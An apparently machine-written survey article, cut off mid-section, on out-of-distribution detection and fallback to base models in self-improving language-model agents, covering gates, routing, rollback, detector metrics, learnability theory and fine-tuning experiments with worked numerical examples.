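# Out-of-distribution detection and fallback to base models in self-improving language-model agents

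## Self-improving agents and what they can fall back to

A self-improving language-model agent is a program built around a large language model that uses its experience with some tasks to change itself so that it does better on similar ones. These changes can make it worse at other tasks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to identify inputs unlike the ones the agent improved on. Fallback returns those inputs, or the whole job, to the version from before the changes.

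MetaMath-7B, a version of Meta's open model Llama-2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, shows how a fine-tuned model can fail on a question outside its specialty. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked it, "Are there nuclear power plants in the US?" Instead of simply answering yes, the model wrote that 30 states have nuclear plants, that 30 out of 50 is 60%, that 60% of 50 is 30, and that the country therefore has 30 nuclear power plants. It gave "30" as its final answer. On a school problem about selling duck eggs, the same model reasoned correctly and reached the right answer, 18 dollars.

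People ran MetaMath's training, so it did not improve itself. A single wrong answer doesn't prove that fine-tuning made the model worse, because the base model, Llama-2, might have got the question wrong too. Proving that requires testing the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

### What an agent is and where it can change

A language model takes in text and returns text. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, notes that the model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt. An agent adds a loop in which the model proposes a step, the surrounding code carries it out, and the result becomes the model's next input. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with booking a flight. A model can explain how to do it, while an agent can go through the airline's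 website, fill in the forms and buy the ticket.

An agent's harness (sometimes called a "scaffold") is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour without altering its weights. It includes the prompts, tools, control code, memory of earlier work, and skills, which are stored instructions, procedures or code that the agent loads when it works on a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness. Self-improvement changes θ, Σ, or both.

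An agent can change its weights by attempting many tasks and training on the attempts that a checker accepts. It can also use reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt and shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It can change its harness by rewriting its instructions, storing a lesson in memory, adding a skill or reordering its workflow.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) changed both the harness and the model's weights for a single task, sorting summaries of Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges. The first version used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got 13.5% right. Another model then read the logs of each run and rewrote the harness, which ended up as a pipeline around a conventional text classifier that works from short character sequences. Accuracy rose to 50.0%. Reinforcement learning on the weights, which rewarded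 gpt-oss-120b for writing better classification code, raised it to 70.1%. The reward came from running that code on the test cases, so the last figure probably overstates accuracy even on this task. It also doesn't measure performance on other tasks, and the pipeline would not help a user who wants a contract summarised.

Whether this counts as *self*-improvement depends on the definition, because a second model proposed the edits. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows outside teachers and verifiers as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions: the updates must come from the agent's experience, they must persist and change its later behaviour, and the agent must be able to explore or start learning on its own. MetaMath does not meet all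 three, but it is still informative because tuning can do the same damage regardless of who chose the data.

How easy a change is to undo depends partly on where it is made. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower, costlier and global in their effects. Keeping the old weights makes a weight change easier to reverse. Hebbar and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of frozen ones, and unloading such an adapter restores the original model exactly.

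### What counts as unfamiliar

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard definition, in which test data are in-distribution when inputs and correct outputs have the same joint probability distribution as in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same, as when the training photographs show dogs on grass and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under *semantic shift*, the relation between input and output changes, as when a classifier for cats and dogs receives a fox.

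These definitions compare whole datasets, but a detector has to judge one input. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD for single inputs. Modern models are trained in several stages, and an input is OOD for a stage if its probability under that stage's data is below some threshold. The nuclear question is in distribution for Llama-2's pretraining text but OOD for the mathematics it was later trained on. For a self-improved agent, the relevant stage is the last one, when it improved itself on a set of tasks.

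Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that papers claim generalization at different levels, which makes the claims hard to compare. Researchers have used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands, to test generalization at several of those levels.

A new instance of a familiar task is a mild form of distribution shift. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) tests agents on ALFWorld's 134 official "out-of-distribution" games, whose rooms do not appear in the familiar games. An agent with a skill library solved 88.31% of them, 21.4 points more than the same agent without skills. But the types of chores were the same as in the familiar games, and *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) objects that such splits stay close to the training distribution. *MemCo* (2026) instead counts an environment as unseen for any agent that has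 gathered no experience there, whether or not the room layout is new.

A tuned model can outperform its untrained base even on new task types. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on four ALFWorld chores, including cleaning and heating objects. On two new chores, it succeeded 58.1% of the time at cooling an object and 36.0% at placing two objects. Prompting the untrained model achieved 42.8% and 21.2%. A router that sent every unfamiliar chore back to the untrained model would therefore have lowered the success rate.

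The subject matter changed for MetaMath, but agent studies often change the whole environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains an agent in one of four settings (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, ALFWorld, a simulated science lab) and tests it in the other three. Because the topic, task types and commands all change at once, a drop in the score cannot be attributed to any one of them.

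The last kind, a new tool interface, can look trivial to a person. The task stays the same and only the way of giving commands changes. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, express the act of walking to a drawer in three ways:

- `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`
- `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`
- `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`

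An agent that issues the first command where the environment accepts only the third gets an error message.

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much renaming actions can hurt an agent's performance. They changed the action names in 16 environments but left the tasks, the effects of each action and the written descriptions alone. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, AgentLM-14b, a model tuned on recorded runs of a stronger model, fell from 61.2 to 4.44 under one set of new names and to 3.08 under another. GPT-5-mini, which had no such tuning, also fell from 36.2 to 1.25 under the second set, so the renaming was not harmless in itself.

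The cleaner comparison is between one model before and after tuning, which Gu and colleagues also made. These are the ALFWorld success rates of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Action names | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 51 |
| First renaming | 47 | 36.5 |
| Second renaming | 52 | 37.5 |

Tuning raised the score by five points on the familiar interface and lowered it by 10.5 and 14.5 points on the others. This pattern makes fallback worth considering. In many of the environments, however, the tuned models still outscored the untuned ones even though they scored lower under the new names. The models also did not improve themselves, because they were trained on ready-made recordings.

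### What "base model" means

Researchers use the term "base model" loosely. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use it for the pretrained model, which has had only its first training on large amounts of text. Hebbar and colleagues use it for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues use "pretrained" loosely too, for agents that are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5.

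Here the base model is the model just before self-improvement began, usually one that already follows instructions. The base agent is that model together with its original harness. In the Chinese criminal charges example, the base agent is gpt-oss-120b in its first harness, the version that scored 13.5%.

A model that has only been pretrained would make a poor substitute because it has learned to continue text rather than carry out requests. It may answer a question with more questions, and it hasn't been trained in the format that a harness expects for tool calls. Wang and colleagues explain that a coding instruction in an unusual format can be familiar from pretraining but OOD for instruction tuning, in which case the model fails to follow the instruction even though it has the relevant knowledge. An agent that fell back to the pretrained model on unfamiliar inputs might avoid the damage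 done by tuning but fail to follow instructions.

If an agent has changed both its weights and its harness, fallback should restore both. Kim and colleagues found that a model tuned under a sparse harness and then given a richer one did worse than one that had the richer harness throughout training. Weights and harness adapt to each other, so restoring only the old weights would create a combination that perhaps nobody has tested.

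### Gates, routing and rollback

A gate checks each proposed change once, before the agent keeps it. It compares the scores of the old and new versions on the same held-out tasks, which were not used in tuning. If the new version does worse, or shows too many regressions (tasks that the agent used to pass and now fails), the gate rejects the change. The idea is older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine of 2003, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected future reward. Practical gates use test results instead of a proof, so they protect only the abilities that the tests cover, and a gate that tested only mathematics would have accepted MetaMath.

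Gao and colleagues describe self-evolution as a chain of versions, each made from the one before. If a gate compares each version only with its predecessor, it can let through a long run of losses that are each too small to notice but together leave the agent performing well below the base agent. Also comparing each version with the base agent guards against this.

Routing chooses which version will answer each input before either one runs. It sends familiar inputs to the self-improved agent and the rest to the base agent, so in principle it can keep the gains on familiar inputs and avoid the losses on others. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest this use for their detector at the end of their paper. Routing needs both versions ready to run and a way to predict, from the input alone, which will do better. Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for which version will do better, as the results on untrained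 chores in ALFWorld showed. On long tasks, the timing of the decision also matters, because an input that looked familiar at the first step may lead to an unfamiliar situation by the tenth.

Rollback replaces a version already in service with an earlier one for all inputs. It needs a saved copy of the earlier version and records good enough to show that performance has declined, so some harm usually comes first. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber as well, to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which backtracks to undo a system's self-modifications and so enforce a long-term rise in the rate of reward. Rollback removes a version's improvements along with its faults. Applied to MetaMath, it would have repaired whatever the tuning broke but also lost the gains in mathematics.

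### How to score a detector

Gates and rollback can work from test results and service records. Routing has to judge inputs one at a time, and its quality rests on the detector, a rule that scores each input for unfamiliarity and raises a flag above some threshold. Two measures recur in the literature, AUROC and FPR95. Suppose a detector has scored ten inputs, with higher scores for the less familiar:

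| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five OOD | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Five in-distribution | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has five inputs of each kind, so there are 25 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input. The top three OOD inputs score higher than all five in-distribution inputs, which accounts for 15 pairs. The OOD input at 0.60 scores higher than every in-distribution input except the one at 0.70, which adds four, and the OOD input at 0.35 scores higher than three. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.88.

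FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives, here the OOD inputs. Four out of five is only 80%, so the detector must catch all five, and the threshold has to come down to 0.35. At that level it also flags the in-distribution inputs at 0.70 and 0.40. Two false alarms out of five give an FPR95 of 0.40, and lower is better. (Some authors count the in-distribution inputs as the positives, which can change FPR95 but leaves AUROC as it was.)

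A few hard cases can worsen FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the OOD input at 0.35 had scored 0.05, AUROC would have fallen to 0.76, but FPR95 would have risen to 1, because a threshold low enough to catch that input flags every input.

Real detectors show the same gap. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues scored MetaMath-7B's answers by a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the pretrained and tuned models give to the same text. The detector separated questions about everyday physical tasks from school mathematics problems almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR95 of 0.01. For yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, which includes the question about nuclear plants, AUROC was 0.72 and FPR95 was 0.93. A router set to catch 95% of the BoolQ questions would also have sent 93% of the mathematics problems away from the model tuned to solve them. How much this would hurt performance depends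 on how much better the tuned model is at mathematics.

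## Theory: why tuning costs elsewhere and when reverting pays

Tuning helped Qwen3-8B with the familiar ALFWorld commands and hurt it with the renamed ones. A short calculus derivation shows one reason why gains on some tasks can bring losses on others. Working out whether handing inputs back to the base agent would help is mostly arithmetic, but it requires quantities that are hard to know in advance.

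### The curvature argument

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat everything an agent can change about itself as a single "capability state" R, which may be its weights, workflow, skills or memory. Each set of tasks has a loss, a number that falls as the agent does better. "Capability erosion" occurs when an update aimed at new tasks raises the agent's loss on old ones.

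Let g be the gradient of the new-task loss, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Training takes a small step of size η the opposite way, from R to R − ηg, which lowers the new-task loss by about η|g|². The effect on the old tasks follows from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

change in old-task loss ≈ −η(g_old · g) + (η²/2)·gᵀHg

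Here g_old is the slope of the old-task loss and H is its curvature (the Hessian matrix). Yu and colleagues assume that the agent starts at a minimum of the old-task loss, where the slope is zero, so only (η²/2)·gᵀHg remains. This term is never negative at a minimum, and it is positive whenever the step has a component along a direction in which the old-task loss curves upwards.

Consider an agent with two adjustable numbers, u and v, and an old-task loss of 5u² + 0.05v². The agent starts at the minimum, u = v = 0. The curvature is 10 along u and 0.1 along v, so the old-task loss is much more sensitive to changes in u. Suppose the new-task gradient g has length 1 and the step size is 0.1. The new-task loss then falls by about 0.1 whichever way g points, but the old-task loss rises by 0.05 if g points along u and by 0.0005, a hundredth as much, if it points along v. For a gradient in between,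 g = (0.6, 0.8), the curvature along g is gᵀHg = 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 3.664, and the old-task loss rises by 0.018.

The increase in old-task loss also grows with the square of the total distance moved. If training on the new tasks keeps moving the model along u, ten steps of 0.1 raise the old-task loss by 5, a hundred times the increase from the first step. A gate that compares each version only with its predecessor and allows a rise of up to 0.5 per step would pass the first five steps, which together raise the old-task loss by 1.25.

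The argument depends on both of its assumptions. If the agent is not at an old-task minimum, the slope term is no longer zero. It can have either sign, and for small steps it outweighs the curvature term. For example, if the agent had started at v = 1, a step of 0.1 towards v = 0 would have lowered the old-task loss from 0.05 to 0.0405. A general-purpose base model is a compromise between many tasks, so it probably has room to improve on most of them individually. That would fit the results on the two ALFWorld chores where reinforcement learning helped even though the agent had not trained on them. The argument is more convincing for tasks on which the agent has already tuned itself, and for the average over everything the base model learned.

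The other assumption is that R can change smoothly. Weights can, because each one can be moved by a tiny amount. A prompt changes by whole words, and adding "always verify the customer's identity first" can alter the agent's behaviour on every task. In a skill library with a fixed capacity, adding one skill may push out another. Such changes have no gradient or Hessian, and a small edit can have a large effect. The definition of erosion still applies to prompts, skills and memory, since it only compares losses before and after a change, but the formula is best read as an analogy for them.

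### Limiting the damage with a penalty

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to discourage movement in the directions that matter to the old tasks. Yu and colleagues add a penalty to the new-task objective, so that the agent chooses its update Δ to minimise

g·Δ + ½ΔᵀH_newΔ + (λ/2)·ΔᵀMΔ

The first two terms approximate the change in the new-task loss. The matrix M sets the penalty for moving in each direction, and λ scales that penalty. The best update is Δ = −(H_new + λM)⁻¹g. If the old-task curvature is at most c times M in every direction, the old-task loss rises by at most about (c/2λ²)·gᵀM⁻¹g, so doubling λ cuts this bound to a quarter.

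The update itself also shrinks as λ grows. To see the cost, take the two-number agent with g = (0.6, 0.8), set the new-task curvature to 1 in both directions, and let M equal the old-task curvature:

| λ | Fall in new-task loss | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |

With a light penalty (λ = 1), the agent keeps 70% of its new learning and avoids 98% of the forgetting, because it can learn mostly through v, which the old tasks hardly use. If the new tasks depended only on u, the same penalty would reduce the new-task gain from 0.50 to 0.09.

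The penalty also requires knowing which directions matter. For weights, Yu and colleagues estimate how important each parameter was to the previous stage's performance and penalise its squared movement in proportion. The estimate comes from the earlier tasks, so it does not specifically protect abilities that those tasks never exercised. For workflows, skills and memory, they replace the quadratic penalty with rules, such as merging similar skills before deleting any. In their experiments these rules also helped, but the bound was not derived for them.

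### When routing pays

Routing avoids this compromise because it doesn't limit how much the self-improved agent can learn. The simplest router sends the base model any input that its detector flags as unfamiliar.

Let p be the share of inputs that are OOD, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. Inputs that the detector doesn't flag go to the self-improved agent either way, so they cancel out of the comparison. Only two groups change hands. The OOD inputs that it catches make up p·t of the total, and each gains the base agent's lead on OOD inputs. The false alarms make up (1 − p)·f, and each loses the base agent's deficit on familiar inputs. The gain over always using the self-improved agent is therefore

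p·t·(base's lead on OOD inputs) − (1 − p)·f·(base's deficit on familiar inputs)

Suppose the self-improved agent scores 80 on familiar inputs and 40 on OOD ones, while the base agent scores 60 and 55. One input in ten is OOD. The detector flags 80% of OOD inputs and 10% of familiar ones, and flagged inputs go to the base agent. Out of 1,000 inputs, the base agent receives 80 OOD inputs, which gain 15 points each, and 90 familiar inputs, which lose 20 points each. The gains total 1,200 points and the losses 1,800, so the average score falls from 76 with the self-improved agent alone to 75.4.

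Routing with this detector loses points overall, even though the base agent is better on OOD inputs. Familiar inputs are nine times as common, so a 10% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. Halving that rate to 5% cuts the loss from false alarms to 900 points, and routing then gains 0.3 points per input. A perfect detector would gain only 1.5 points per input.

Rearranging the formula gives a break-even condition. Routing pays if

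t/f > ((1 − p)/p) × (deficit/lead)

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 × 20/15 = 12, so with a detection rate of 80%, the false alarm rate has to be below 6.7%. The original detector would reach the break-even point if one input in seven were OOD. The share of OOD inputs matters as much as the quality of the detector, and it can change after deployment even if the agent stays the same.

The condition shows how much the MetaMath detector's FPR95 matters. If one input in ten were OOD, an FPR95 of 0.01, as on everyday physical tasks, would make routing worthwhile even if the base model's lead on OOD inputs were only a tenth of its deficit in mathematics. At 0.93, as on BoolQ, the lead would have to be almost nine times the deficit. A stricter threshold might do better, since an operator can choose to catch fewer than 95% of OOD inputs.

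The formula uses average scores, which are accurate only if the flagged inputs are typical of their group. If false alarms fall mostly on unusual inputs within the familiar group where the self-improved agent is already weak, they lower performance less than the formula suggests. The formula also omits the resources needed to keep two agents ready.

### What theory allows a detector to learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can, in general, learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. Their work extends a 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on in-distribution examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as its sample grows. It must do so for every pair of in-distribution and OOD sources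 under consideration.

If those pairs can be anything, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial set of rules, because familiar and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose that a mathematics agent's familiar inputs include "What is 15% of 80?" and that shoppers, whose questions otherwise count as OOD, sometimes ask it too. Whether to flag the question depends on how common shoppers are. The training sample contains no shoppers, so it looks the same whether they make up 1% of later traffic or 60%, and no single rule is best in both cases.

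Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable when no input could come from both sources. Their result covers sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, even though a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification. They proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the need to pick a threshold is not the cause.

Fang and colleagues also found that, for standard fully connected neural networks and sources that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, but one too large for this result to help in practice. More usefully, detection can succeed when the familiar data come from a limited number of known sources and, for each source, one rule works well against every OOD source that might accompany it. They conclude that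 "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different settings need different detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that the theory had been more pessimistic than practice warranted. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the data source, rather than requiring one number to suffice for all sources. Even under this definition, and with no limit on the rules, detection is not guaranteed to be learnable when the two sources do not overlap, because any finite sample leaves gaps between its points where OOD inputs could lie. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

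Their other results are more encouraging. Detection becomes learnable under the relaxed definition if the familiar and OOD inputs always lie more than some fixed distance τ apart. The method accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an OOD input, and it raises fewer false alarms as examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the sources don't overlap and either one has a suitably smooth probability density. In both cases, if the familiar region has a known maximum size, a single sample size suffices for all sources. That sample may be enormous, because the number of examples needed to cover a region tends to grow exponentially with its number of dimensions.

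A detector can't use a difference between inputs that its features don't capture. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could reveal dogs as OOD. A common distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier had never needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of larger image models, using labelled examples of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage that real detectors lack. It still could not cleanly separate the two on the harder test sets.

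Li and colleagues argue that detectors of this type measure only proxies for whether an input is out of distribution. Distance-based detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features, and uncertainty-based ones measure how uncertain the model is between the labels it knows. But a model can be uncertain about a familiar input that is ambiguous, and confident about an unfamiliar one.

How far this applies to language-model agents is debatable. The classifiers that Li and colleagues criticise learned only from in-distribution classes, whereas a self-improved agent has a base model that was trained on text about almost everything. The MetaMath detector's likelihood ratio makes use of this. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, such a ratio is optimal when both sources' true probabilities are known. An operator may also have logs of unfamiliar requests from before the agent improved itself,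 and the impossibility theorems assume no such data. A detector for one agent and its usual traffic could therefore still work well, even though the theorems rule out one that works everywhere.

### Unfamiliarity and base advantage

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would not solve the routing problem, because the base agent does not always do better on them. In the ALFWorld studies, the base agent did better than the tuned one on renamed commands but worse on new chores.

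The worked example can be filled in to show how much this matters. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, so that a score of 80 means 80% right. The average scores don't determine how often the two agents fail on the same inputs, but the following counts for 1,000 inputs are consistent with them:

| | Only the base agent is right | All other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (900) | 45 | 855 |
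| Unfamiliar (100) | 25 | 75 |

The base agent is right and the self-improved agent wrong on 70 inputs, 45 of which are familiar. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would leave those 45 with the self-improved agent. It would hand all 100 unfamiliar inputs to the base agent, gaining 25 right answers but losing 10 that only the self-improved agent gets right. The net gain is 15 right answers, the same 1.5 points as before. A router that predicted perfectly which agent would be right could hand over only the 70 inputs and gain 7 points.

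No real router could reach 7 points, since some of those differences would be luck that vanished on a second attempt. Improving a detector also has a ceiling, because the detector's score depends on the table's row while the benefit of handing over depends on the column. Unfamiliarity is useful to a router only to the extent that row and column are correlated. They are correlated here, since only the base agent is right on 25% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones.

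### From rejecting an input to handing it over

A simpler version of this choice is whether a classifier should answer or decline, a problem that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C.-K. Chow's work in 1957. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a fixed loss c. The expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong, so the classifier should decline whenever that probability exceeds c, which is known as Chow's rule. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with two classes and c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between.

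Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty, where an input resembles little or nothing in the training data. A classifier can be confident about a novel input. Suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of showing a fox, 9% of showing a cat and 1% of showing a dog. A classifier that has only the classes "cat" and "dog" must split all the probability between them, so it predicts "cat" with 90% confidence. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would accept that answer.

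In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived the best rule for when a model should decline an input, given that it can make errors on familiar data and also receive OOD inputs. The rule adds a weighted chance of error on familiar data to a weighted ratio of the input's OOD probability to its in-distribution probability, and the model declines if the sum is too high. Setting the weight on the ratio to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting the weight on the error term to zero gives a pure OOD detector. They also proved that in some cases no fixed confidence threshold reproduces the best decisions.

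Declining carries a fixed penalty in all of these rules, but the penalty for handing an input to the base agent depends on how well that agent answers. Research on "learning to defer" deals with this case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to train a classifier together with a rule for passing inputs to an expert, using samples of the expert's past decisions. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the penalty for passing an input on combines the expert's error with a fixed amount for consulting the expert.

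Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, with two fixed models, the best rule is to hand an input to the second model exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for handing over. For fallback, the first model is the self-improved agent and the second is the base agent. The break-even formula averages this difference in the chance of being right over the inputs that a detector flags. The loss from a wrong decision is the size of the difference, after allowing for the handover penalty, so mistakes on inputs that both agents handle about equally well do little harm.

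The rule also explains when the self-improved agent's own confidence is enough to decide on fallback. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that confidence works perfectly if it ranks inputs in the same order as the gap between the two models does. This holds, for instance, when the second model is equally reliable on every input, which is unlikely for a base agent. Suppose the self-improved agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on one input and 70% on another, while the base agent has 20% and 90%. A confidence rule hands over the first input before the second, although only the second benefits. Jitkrittum and colleagues add that confidence can also fail when labels are noisy or when the data shift between training and test, and fallback is meant for such shifts.

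Sometimes neither the tuned model nor the base model can help. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss into a part that a better model could remove and a part that no model could, such as the loss from an ambiguous question. Its router passes an input to a second model only if the removable part is large, and abstains if the rest is large. The analysis assumes that the second model is at least as good everywhere, which isn't true of a base agent, but the distinction is still useful. Wang and colleagues point out that if a question depends on a private document or on events after training, no feasible change to the weights supplies the answer. Reverting a change doesn't supply it either. Such inputs are unfamiliar to both versions, so the agent should look something up, use a tool or ask a person.

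The best rule needs each agent's chance of being right on each input, which is hardest to estimate when the input is unfamiliar. *SeLMRoute* (2026) describes a router that learns from records of how several models performed, and its accuracy fell on datasets missing from those records. Leaving out a whole domain, such as mathematics or code, is a harder test because the router has no records of how the models behave there. An operator who knows little about an unfamiliar domain may have no better signal for choosing an agent than the input's unfamiliarity.

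Disagreement between the two versions is a signal that is easier to obtain. If both would give the same answer, switching between them changes nothing. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) trains a small probe to predict when a weak and a strong model will disagree, which requires no correct answers, and finds that the probe guides routing better than standard measures of the weak model's uncertainty. In that setting, the strong model is the natural choice when the two disagree. Neither a base agent nor its self-improved version is the natural choice on every input, so choosing between them still requires knowing which tends to be right on which kinds of input. Gates need only average performance rather than a prediction for each input, and statistical tests on those averages can limit the risk of accepting a harmful change.

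## Experiments on models whose weights were tuned

The curvature argument suggests that tuning can harm performance on other tasks, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens. Researchers have tested this by tuning a model on one kind of task and scoring it on others. Many tuned models kept their old abilities or beat their base models in unfamiliar settings. Some models' scores fell sharply, and a few models collapsed even on the tasks they were being trained on.

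### Distorted features in image models

Some of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting pretrained image models to new classification tasks. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Linear probing trains only the last layer, the "head", which turns the network's internal features into a label. They tested each method on familiar images and on images from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs. Averaged over ten such shifts, full fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on familiar images (85% versus 83%) but lower on shifted images (59% versus 66%).

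Full fine-tuning changes the features only along directions in which the training inputs vary. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), the right output is 2a + 2b, and the pretrained network computes the feature a + b. In the training data, b is always zero. Linear probing learns to multiply the feature by 2, which gives the right output for every input. Full fine-tuning adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. If the multiplier starts at zero and the steps are very small, training ends with a feature of about 1.6a + b and a multiplier of about 1.25. The output is then about 2a + 1.25b, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever b is not zero.

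Kumar and colleagues analysed a setting with good pretrained features and a large shift, and found that full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on shifted inputs throughout training, so stopping early would not help. Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model did help. This scored one point higher than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar images and ten points higher on shifted ones. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on shifted images when the pretrained features were poor or the shifted images were very similar to the familiar ones.

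This experiment has no true base score, because a pretrained image model has no output layer for the new task. Linear probing is the nearest substitute. A language model starts with a trained output layer, so this kind of distortion probably matters less for it.

### Training on a model's own answers

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) studied language models that learn from their own answers. They first trained each model on a task's existing solutions. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers to every training question and trained on them in one of three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the correct answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the third method alternated between the two. The best version of Mistral-7B, an open model, solved 72.8% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark,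 up from 61.8% before these rounds. Gains usually levelled off after four or five rounds.

Over the same rounds, the models' answers became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Wu and colleagues also tested the GSM8K-trained models on algebra problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. Accuracy fell over the rounds under supervised fine-tuning and the alternating method. It rose under DPO, but the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels widened.

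Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved performance on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but a wider relative gap doesn't prove this. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and stayed at 10% on the hardest, the relative gap would grow from 75% to 83% without any loss on hard problems. They also measured the changes relative to a version of the model already trained on GSM8K's solutions, so the results don't show whether the original model would have been better at algebra.

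### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers written by people or by another model, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded success, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

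A method can forget little only because it learned little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the methods at equal performance on the new task. They measured the language models' forgetting on six benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. With reinforcement learning, these scores stayed nearly unchanged as the model improved at its new task. Supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

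Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best was the KL divergence between the base and tuned models, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

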